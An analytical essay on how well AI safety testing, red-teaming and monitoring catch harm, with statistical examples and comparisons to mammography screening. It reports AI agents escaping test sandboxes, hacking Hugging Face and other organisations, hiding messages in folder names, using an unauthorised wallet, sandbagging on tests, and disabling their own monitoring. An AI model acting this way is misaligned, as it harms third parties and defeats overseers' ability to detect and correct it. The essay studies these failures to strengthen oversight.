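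A developer can always report an upper limit on the harm rate. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test requests, the limit is the highest harm rate that would still produce that result 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05 gives 0.57%, or one in 174. If users sent the model a million such requests, a harm rate at that limit would mean about 5,700 harmful answers.

All these figures assume independent requests, and real test sets break that assumption. Their writers often produce many versions of a request from one template, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests in each family and ρ is how strongly their results correlate. With 25 requests in a family and a correlation of 0.1:

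520 ÷ [1 + (24 × 0.1)] = 153

With 153 independent requests, the ratio for harm rates of 1% and 0.5% is about 0.46 instead of 0.07. Kaur treats this substitution as a rough approximation, but any such clustering makes a clean result weaker evidence.

Outsiders can rarely make this correction. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents described how much the trials depended on one another. Even an exact count can be ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, reported a problem with 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had collected five answers to each prompt. The card does not give the number of bad answers among all 1,640, which would show a rate closer to what users would experience.

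### What a failed attack proves

Red-teamers do not have to work through a fixed list. They can adapt each attempt to the model's last answer, so a skilled team may find weaknesses that thousands of stock requests would miss. Kaur extends the formula to cover this by replacing the harm rate with the chance that a whole attack campaign succeeds, which is q₁ against an unsafe model and q₀ against a safe one. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is

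(1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 0.11

If stock requests produce harm 0.1% of the time, a tester would need about 4,400 of them to learn as much. If the campaign instead breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, it fails against 10% and 15% of them respectively, and the ratio rises to 0.67. Five failures in a row are then weaker evidence of safety than one failure by the more selective campaign. If the campaign breaks 90% of both, the ratio is 1 and a failure gives no evidence about whether the model is safe.

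A red-team exercise is therefore informative about a model's overall safety only if it succeeds more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. This holds for successful attacks as well as failed ones. A success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by the ratio of those two success rates, q₁ ÷ q₀. The ratio is 9 for the selective campaign and 1.06 for the one that succeeds against nearly every model. CAD had the same weakness as the second campaign, because it marked so many healthy women's films that a mark was poor evidence of cancer. A successful attack still shows the developer a specific vulnerability to fix.

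Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and real ones are scarce. Developers tend to report an attack success rate, which can't separate the two kinds of campaign on its own. To learn q₁, testers have to attack a model they already know is unsafe. Laboratories routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost never publish how often attacks on them succeed. Finding q₀ is even harder because it requires a model that really is safe.

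The assumption that trials are independent also matters here. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial requires a different tester who starts again without knowing about the first attempt. Kaur thinks the main open question about the analysis is how useful adaptive attacks are against very rare harms.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that red-teaming results also depend on the team's make-up and instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. They warn that the risk may still be high when a red team finds nothing, particularly if the team had limited access or resources.

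A successful attack may also matter less than it seems. Red-teamers usually stop once the model has produced something dangerous. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that red-teaming reports rarely include what the same person could have done with ordinary tools such as a search engine. They propose dividing people's performance with the model by their performance without it. If 30% of volunteers completed a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model and 25% did so with a search engine, the ratio would be 1.2, and the model would have added little. Such experiments can take months, and the developer may have released a newer model by then.

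### Whether test results carry over to use

A clean result applies only to the kind of request that was in the test. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, sent 75 harmful requests in English to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, and got no unsafe answers. By the calculation above, that puts the harm rate below 3.9% with 95% confidence. The same 75 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe answers out of 375, or 9.3%. Software translated the requests and labelled the answers, and no native speakers checked the labels, so the exact rate is doubtful. But the English result was a poor guide to the other languages.

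Gaikwad compares this with the pulse oximeter, whose makers calibrated it mostly on people with light skin. Doctors had used oximeters for decades when a 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real behaviour the evaluation gap. Part of it comes from benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, that do not measure what their makers intended. For example, a model may find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Testers also can't foresee every way a model might fail, and researchers have bypassed some models' safety training by rewording a harmful request. Even models with similar scores can treat users differently. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warm made errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or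 giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than before, although their benchmark scores barely changed.

The format of a question can also change a model's score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Removing the options raised scores by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It lowered scores by 9.2 points on a general knowledge test included for comparison.

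Some of this gap may come from the grading rather than the question format, because a program picked out the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the free-form ones. Gringras fixed the design of this comparison before collecting the data, but filed advance plans in a public registry only for the other parts of the study. The format result suggests that scores depend heavily on the whole testing method, though the exact size of the effect still has to be confirmed.

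In the preregistered main study, Gringras collected 60,112 scored answers from six models to measure how safety scores change when developers build other software around a model, as they do for AI agents. Two common designs for this software changed average scores by less than two points. A third, which splits a task into pieces and hands them out separately, lowered scores by 7.3 points, apparently in part because it dropped the options from multiple-choice questions. On the sycophancy test, this third design lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. A developer that had tested only the models without the added software could not have predicted either change.

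Gringras concludes that a single overall safety score is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. The study estimated the score's reliability at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the margin of error ran from 0 to 0.88, so the reliability remains largely unknown and may not be low. The study covered everyday faults such as bias, not the catastrophic dangers that concern legislators most.

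Many benchmarks don't account for how serious a failure would be or how often it would happen. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. A pass or fail rate was the main or only measure in 79%, and only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm. Most (81%) covered only risks that researchers already knew about, and about a third stated which risks they left out.

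One of their suggestions is to multiply the failure rate by the share of real requests that are of that kind. Claude 3 Haiku, another older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm and 5.93% concerned sexual content:

self-harm: 2.2% × 0.05% = 0.0011%, or about 1 request in 91,000

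sexual content: 15.2% × 5.93% = 0.90%, or about 1 request in 111

(Yu and colleagues report 0.12% for sexual content, which does not match their formula.) The failure rates differ by a factor of seven, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. That doesn't settle which problem a developer should fix first, because one bad answer about self-harm could lead to someone's death.

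Some of the people who build benchmarks share these doubts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them in *Between Rigor and Reality*. Those working in industry relied on red-teaming, user logs and feedback for their own safety evaluations, not on published benchmarks. One interviewee worried that benchmarks could give developers a false sense of safety. Five people is a small sample, but if their experience is common, companies don't act on the scores that outsiders can compare.

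### Models that recognise a test

According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In experiments, some models have also performed worse in an evaluation than they could have, which researchers call sandbagging. Such behaviour could hide a dangerous ability until after release.

Suppose, for illustration, that models recognise nine in ten test requests as tests and answer those safely. Two models that do harm 1% and 0.5% of the time in real use would then fail only 0.1% and 0.05% of test requests. A clean result on 520 requests would be 0.77 times as likely from the worse model as from the better one, instead of 0.07 times, so it would lose most of its value as evidence for telling them apart.

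It would be worse if only the more harmful model recognised tests. It would fail 0.1% of the time in the test, against 0.5% for the better model, and a clean result would point to the wrong one:

(0.999 ÷ 0.995)⁵²⁰ = about 8

If a model behaves differently under test, a larger test would only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer. Kaur notes that trying the test on a model already known to be unsafe is of limited help, because the new model may behave differently under test even if the known one does not.

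### What testing has caught

Tests are on the third rung of the ladder of evidence because they have changed what developers do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests didn't establish that the models were dangerous, so nobody knows whether the safeguards stopped anyone. But a false alarm here does far less harm than unnecessary surgery, if the safeguards rarely block legitimate work.

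Developers have also found and fixed some faults before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 printed an early version's answers helping with dangerous requests next to the released version's refusals. OpenAI chose the examples, so they show that it fixed some faults but not what share of them it fixed.

Developers also seem to fix weaknesses that outsiders publish. In 2023 researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by using languages other than English. Gaikwad's rate of 9.3% is far lower, although it comes from a different model and method.

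Outside reviewers have also found faults in developers' risk reports. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on its models' risks. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

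In August, in the public version of its next report, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR read in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

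METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Most of METR's team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them, and that the benchmark estimate alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the assumptions. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

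Access has varied between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to base their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For the November reviews, METR saw private data and spoke to researchers but did not try the unreleased models itself.

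These reviews are good evidence that informed outsiders can catch errors and imprecise claims that the public would miss, but they do not show that catching them prevented any harm. Such reviews may also become more difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR article from later in November, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

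### Break-ins during security tests

Testing AI models is riskier than running CAD on old films, which could not hurt anyone. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, describes how one of them hacked into Hugging Face to look for the solutions to the security test it was taking.

Anthropic began checking its own records two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), one model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and another scanned about 9,000 targets.

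These incidents were rare. Willison quotes Anthropic's count of six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. If the company had checked only 520 runs chosen at random, it would very probably have found nothing:

(1 − 1/23,500)⁵²⁰ = 98%

In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found records that its full search had left out, including those of a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model online. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards it puts on its released models, which is normal in tests of hacking ability.

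Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given the model internet access for a security test, and no configuration error was involved.

Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier system cards, though possibly not before the January break-in, and knowing about them evidently did not prevent the damage.

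Developers still have reason to test hacking ability, because an untested model could do similar damage after release, when far more people would be using it. But the tests that reveal the most about dangerous abilities also need the best isolation, and they can harm organisations that never agreed to take part.

### Whether tested models cause fewer incidents

None of these studies links more or better testing to fewer incidents after release. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management practices, which include testing and red-teaming, "remains limited". They blamed a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. There is evidence that testing detects known cases and changes some decisions, but very little on whether it reduces harm.

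Comparing incident rates across models would not show whether testing prevents incidents. Developers have reason to test their most powerful models hardest, and those models can also do the most damage. Heavily tested models could therefore have more incidents than lightly tested ones even if every test helped.

A trial of individual fixes is more promising, and a large developer would have no trouble finding enough users. Suppose harm occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000, and a fix for a fault that red-teamers found would halve it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the formula from the oximeter example gives

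7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.00005) ÷ (0.0001 − 0.00005)² = 471,000 conversations in each group

A popular chatbot handles close to a million conversations very quickly, so its developer could test a fix by giving it to a randomly chosen half of users first and comparing the two halves. This would be acceptable for a milder fault such as flattery, but no responsible company would leave half its users with a model that it knew could help build a weapon. The trial would also depend on the accuracy of the developer's monitoring tools, because people could not read that many conversations to check for harm.

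## What is known about whether AI monitoring catches harm

To measure how often its released models do harm, a developer first has to find the harm. Users report some of it, but a large service handles far more sessions than people could read, so developers rely on monitoring tools. They have published many cases that they caught but very little about how many they missed. Bengio and colleagues note that developers vary widely in how much they reveal about their monitoring.

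### From an AI system's activity to a response

Monitoring starts with software that records what the AI system does, sometimes including its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. The monitor reads the record and flags anything suspicious. A person or another AI model then reviews the flag. If the reviewer finds a real problem, someone responds, perhaps by stopping the session, closing the account or warning the people affected.

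OpenAI runs a monitoring system for companies that build AI agents on its models, and *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide for those companies, describes the system's gaps. The system does not cover requests sent through one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, although other safety checks do. For some of the requests it does cover, it can send an alert but can't stop the conversation. It can also miss problems or flag legitimate work.

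A flag from this system means only that someone should look at what the agent did. The alert gives at most a category of concern, not a transcript, so the customer's reviewer has to reconstruct events from the company's own records. The response may also come too late, because the monitor checks the agent's work without pausing it. The agent may have deleted a file before the monitor flags a problem, and stopping the conversation does not restore the file.

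Losses at each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor sees 90% of harmful sessions and flags 99% of those, that reviewers recognise 90% of the flagged ones, and that they act in time on 80% of the ones they recognise:

90% × 99% × 90% × 80% = 64%

A developer could truthfully advertise this monitor as 99% accurate at flagging harmful sessions, even though it would miss more than a third of the harm.

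### How monitoring failed before the Hugging Face break-in

In the best-documented failure, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store, which becomes their message board |
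| Late May | An internal team sees agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 to 8 July | After an outage, the security team rebuilds the store, and agents soon set up a new board |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses a break-in |
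| 19 July | Another security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Collection failed because OpenAI used its chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. Staff still had two chances to stop the agents. The people handling the July outage did not know about the message board their colleagues had seen in May. The 27 June alert was correct, and responders traced it to agents using the board to move through the network, but they let the test continue.

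OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had already used the incident to improve how well its monitor finds this kind of behaviour, so the test resembles trying CAD on films where doctors already know where the cancer is. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they did not act on an alert.

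OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes staff less likely to wrongly let the activity continue, but it also leads to more needless pauses. The number of extra pauses depends on the number of false alarms.

### One million sessions

Suppose, again for illustration, that an AI service handles a million sessions and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

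correct flags: 10 × 99% = 9.9

false flags: 999,990 × 1% = about 10,000

Only about one in 1,000 flags is correct. The monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless sessions for half of its flags to be correct.

If a person spends ten minutes on each flag, the review takes about 1,670 hours. A developer could instead have a more capable AI model read the flagged sessions first. Suppose this model recognises 90% of the harmful sessions and mistakes 2% of the harmless ones for harmful.

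| | Flags for people to read | Harmful sessions among them | Hours of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | About 10,010 | 9.9 | 1,670 |
| Monitor, then a second AI model | About 209 | 8.9 | 35 |

If the million sessions were one day's traffic, the second model would cut the reviewers needed from about 210 to four or five. One in every 23 sessions they read would be harmful. But the service would miss one more of its ten harmful sessions, and each response would wait for another check. The second model would need only modest computing power because it would read only about 1% of the traffic.

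The 2% may be optimistic. If the first model flags a harmless session, such as a student's security exercise, as hacking, the second model may well do the same. The second check helps most when it uses different information, for example the account's history.

As with mammograms, a larger share of flags is correct where harm is more common. If one session in 100 were harmful, half of the same monitor's flags would be correct. This is a good reason to monitor risky activity, such as hacking tests, most closely.

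The example also understates the chance of catching people who misuse a model repeatedly. If a monitor caught 20% of harmful sessions, and each session were an independent chance, it would flag a criminal who needed 20 sessions at least once about 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰). In practice the figure would be lower, because a way of disguising harmful requests that works once will often work again.

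### What constant false alarms do to reviewers

The arithmetic holds only if reviewers stay equally careful however many false flags they see. Hospitals have long been a test of that condition, because bedside monitors sound alarms all day. In a study published in 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive care patients over 31 days. Of the 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. About one in nine was therefore real, compared with one in 1,000 in the example above.

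Staff who hear many alarms may start to ignore them, turn them down or respond late, a problem hospitals call alarm fatigue. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 98 reported alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. Some involved alarms that staff had switched off or could not hear, so fatigue was not the only cause.

Christopher Bonafide and colleagues found more direct evidence by filming nurses at work in a children's hospital in Philadelphia. The more needless alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer she took to respond to the next one. The nurses may have been behaving sensibly, like radiologists who ignored most of CAD's marks, but they then respond just as slowly to a real emergency.

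Computer security teams face a similar problem. In 2013, security software at the American retailer Target detected intruders who went on to steal about 40 million card numbers. Target later said its staff had looked at the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up, much as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026. Neither case proves that fatigue caused the mistake, but both show that a correct alert can reach qualified people without prompting them to act.

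Nobody seems to have published comparable measurements for people who review flags about AI systems. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that human review can be a mere formality if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. This is an argument, not a finding, but a developer could check it by recording how long reviewers spend on each flag and how often they overrule the monitor. Automation bias, which Bengio and colleagues list among the limits of human oversight, could also lead a reviewer to accept an all-clear from the second AI model too readily.

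### What developers caught, and how late

Monitoring has caught serious misuse. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it described a spying campaign that had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, and it banned the accounts and warned affected organisations. Monitoring led Anthropic to act in both cases, but neither report can show how many other criminals and spies went unnoticed, or whether the ones it banned switched to another company's model.

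OpenAI has sometimes taken months to detect incidents involving its own agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had listed 19 incidents on its disclosure page by mid-October. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four newest entries were all from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

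On 26 June, one of those agents paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online and had no permission to use. OpenAI found out in September. Another agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI model grading that agent's work marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect, so it did not reliably treat the break-in as a problem. Both agents had questioned in their chains of thought whether they should go ahead, so the evidence was in OpenAI's records, and a monitor reading them at the time might have found it.

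These delays are partly a result of more thorough searching. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic, and a company that searches its old records will find old incidents. Late detection is better than none, but it doesn't help a wallet's owner whose money is already gone.

Outsiders revealed some incidents before OpenAI did. Hugging Face announced its break-in three days before an alert led OpenAI to stop the tests. In September, researchers and journalists reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI then published a voluntary framework for disclosing such incidents.

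The wiki case may not have been a failure of monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. If so, OpenAI had detected the problem and kept quiet. The EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but an overrun wiki does not clearly count as either.

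### Missed cases

By 26 September OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It is tempting to read such a number as a sign of very good monitoring or very bad models. It cannot show either, because the detection rate depends on a number that nobody has:

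detection rate = cases caught ÷ (cases caught + cases missed)

OpenAI's list of 19 incidents does not show what share of incidents the company found. The list would look the same if OpenAI had missed one other incident, and so found 95% of them, or missed 171 and found 10%. A longer list next year could mean that agents behave worse, that monitors work better or that the company discloses more.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, 18 of them from METR's own tests. In none of them did the agent effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all if someone had applied it. This suggests that better coverage would catch many cases without new technology. But an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to end up on such a list,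 and METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports.

Incidents that outsiders find independently offer one way to estimate the misses. Suppose outsiders report ten incidents and the developer's monitor had already flagged five of them. That suggests a detection rate of about 50%. If the monitor had flagged 20 incidents altogether, the total would be around

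20 ÷ 50% = 40

Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method works only if the monitor is as likely to catch incidents that outsiders notice as incidents they don't. An agent that writes on a public wiki is unusually visible to outsiders, so the estimate could be well off. The estimate would still be more informative than a count of caught cases, and a developer needs only to record whether its monitor had flagged each incident before outsiders reported it.

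### Measurements that would show whether a monitor works

Planted test cases give the most direct measure of sensitivity. Testers insert simulated harmful sessions that cannot hurt anyone and count how many lead to the right response. If the monitor and its reviewers catch 299 out of 299, the developer can be 95% confident that they catch at least 99% of cases like those. The reviewers must not know which sessions are planted, and there should be few enough that real work feels normal. Even a perfect score covers only the kinds of harm the testers thought of. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July hid their messages in folder names, which few testers would have thought to try.

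Random audits of unflagged activity can find problems that nobody anticipated. Reviewers take a random sample of the sessions that the monitor passed and read them closely. The difficulty is the size of the sample. If they read 10,000 sessions and find no harm, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 300 missed sessions per million. In the earlier example the monitor caught 9.9 harmful sessions per million, so this clean audit would be compatible with a detection rate as low as

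9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 300) = 3%

Auditors would need about 300,000 clean sessions to show that the monitor catches at least half of the harm. At ten minutes per session, reading them would take 50,000 hours.

AI judges could do much of that reading. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using them to search millions of conversations for misbehaviour. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the company's rules for its models, and users seemed unable to perceive some of the problems. Auditors who search where problems are likely find more cases per hour, but they cannot estimate the overall rate unless they also sample the other conversations and weight the results to account for how they were sampled. People would also need to check some of the judges' decisions, including those on conversations they judged free of problems.

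Time to response should be measured from the first harmful action until the harmful activity stops. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the 27 June alert, but the tests ran for another 22 days. Timing only how fast staff answer an alert would make that response look good. OpenAI's 30-minute limit starts when staff receive the alert, so it excludes any time the agent spent acting before the monitor detected it. Developers should publish the slowest cases along with the typical ones, because a fast-moving agent can do most of its damage in the slow ones.

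## What the mammography case predicts for AI, and where the comparison fails

In 2007 a large study found that CAD had made screening less accurate, yet most clinics kept using it and Medicare kept paying a separate fee for it until the end of 2016. If the reasons were peculiar to mammography, they say little about AI. If they lie in how people approve, pay for and defend safety tools in general, an AI evaluation or monitoring tool that prevents no harm could last just as long. The general argument has four premises:

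1. People accept a tool because it does well on a surrogate measure.
2. Those who adopt it gain money or protection from using it, whatever it achieves.
3. Use therefore spreads until it becomes the norm.
4. Once the tool is the norm, few people are left without it to compare, and few have a reason to test it.

If all four are true, a tool that does not work can stay in use for years. But a tool with this history may still be useful. The pulse oximeter had much the same history, and anaesthetists were probably right to adopt it.

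CAD fits the fourth premise only loosely. Some clinics still worked without it, so Lehman's team had a comparison group, but practice barely changed after the evidence came out. A norm can therefore keep a useless tool in use either by making it hard to test or by leaving people with little reason to act on the results. For CAD, the second seems to have mattered more.

### How well the premises fit AI

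Legislators and customers have mostly accepted AI safety tools on surrogate measures such as test scores, and sometimes on weaker evidence. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that companies' safety claims became acceptable more because of a visible routine than because of the methods' proven abilities. In this routine, a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, attacks it and trains it again.

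They also argue that testing can never guarantee safety, by analogy with ordinary software. Each yes-or-no choice in a program can double the number of paths through it, so 20 choices can give about a million paths, and testers can try only a sample. A language model accepts far more inputs than that. They are right, but a tool that halved the harm would be well worth having even without a guarantee. Their point about acceptance is more useful here, though companies' public statements are only indirect evidence of what persuades regulators.

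The premise about rewards is only partly true for AI. European law can punish a company for skipping an evaluation, and a certificate may help win a customer, whether or not the evaluation or certificate prevents harm. But developers also have reasons to want tools that work. A clinic lost little when CAD failed to mark a cancer that the radiologist would have missed anyway, whereas a developer whose monitoring misses a break-in may face an official investigation, as OpenAI did after its models got into Hugging Face. This incentive is weaker when the harm is spread thinly over many users, or when nobody can tell which company's model helped a criminal.

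Safety testing is already the norm among the largest AI developers, and people in the field want more of it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 98% of respondents agreed that laboratories trying to build human-level AI should hire outside red teams before deploying powerful models. But a norm among half a dozen companies is more fragile than one among thousands of clinics, because two or three companies could end it by dropping out.

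AI differs most from mammography in that widespread adoption of a tool need not eliminate the comparison group. A developer can switch a monitoring tool on for a random half of its users even if every competitor uses the same tool for everyone. Whether it does so and publishes the result depends on its incentives. But a company cannot test an annual audit or a published safety framework this way, because these apply to the whole company. The argument from CAD therefore applies best to practices that a company adopts as a whole, and least to software that it can turn off for some users.

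### Four predictions that could prove false

If the argument is sound, AI safety tools should develop in ways that people can check over the next few years.

| Prediction | What happened with CAD | What would count against it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rules will require use of a tool before they require proof that it works | Medicare paid for each use and set no condition on results | The White House accord's minimum standards, due by 31 January 2027, or California's criteria for auditors, due by 1 May, set a share of planted faults that a tool or auditor must find |
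| Companies will spend most on what an auditor can check | Clinics bought a machine whose use they could bill for | Developers regularly pay for searches of unflagged sessions, although no rule or customer asks for them |
| Poor results will change practice slowly | Separate payment ended about ten years after the first large unfavourable study | Within two years of a large study finding that a required tool does not work, regulators drop the requirement or most developers replace the tool |
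| Comparison will get harder as use spreads | By 2012 radiologists used CAD on 83% of screening mammograms in a major research network | Developers keep a randomly chosen group without a tool after it has become standard, and publish the results |

Some of these predictions test the argument better than others. Most current laws already require use or reporting without proof of benefit, so more laws of that kind would add little support. A careful legislator who thought the danger urgent might also write the same law. The prediction about spending is hard to check because outsiders rarely see how a developer divides its safety budget.

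The prediction of slow change is more informative because we have good reason to expect the opposite. Software companies often replace tools, and they employ people who can read a statistical study. If several of them dropped a popular safety test soon after researchers discredited it, the comparison with CAD would be much weaker.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City already requires testing of one kind of AI. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer that relies on such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

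The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance:

40% ÷ 50% = 0.8

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires an audit but sets no pass mark and no consequence for a bad result. An employer could therefore post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also do not specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

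For software that gives each candidate a score, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argued in *Local Law 144* (2023), before enforcement began, that this measure cannot reliably detect bias. They worked for Holistic AI, a firm that sells such audits. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, which looks fair. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

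Few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 in the law's first six months. In late 2023, Wright's team had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants.

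The missing audits do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some applicant-tracking software does no scoring, and the law applies only when a score carries enough weight in the decision, which each employer judges for itself. Of 26 employers that answered questions from Wright's team, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call a missing audit "null compliance" because it may mean a violation, an exemption or no software at all. Their sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University students, so it may not represent the city's employers.

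The posted audits may overrepresent good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright's team collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a related study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. An employer has reason to withhold a poor result because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination suit.

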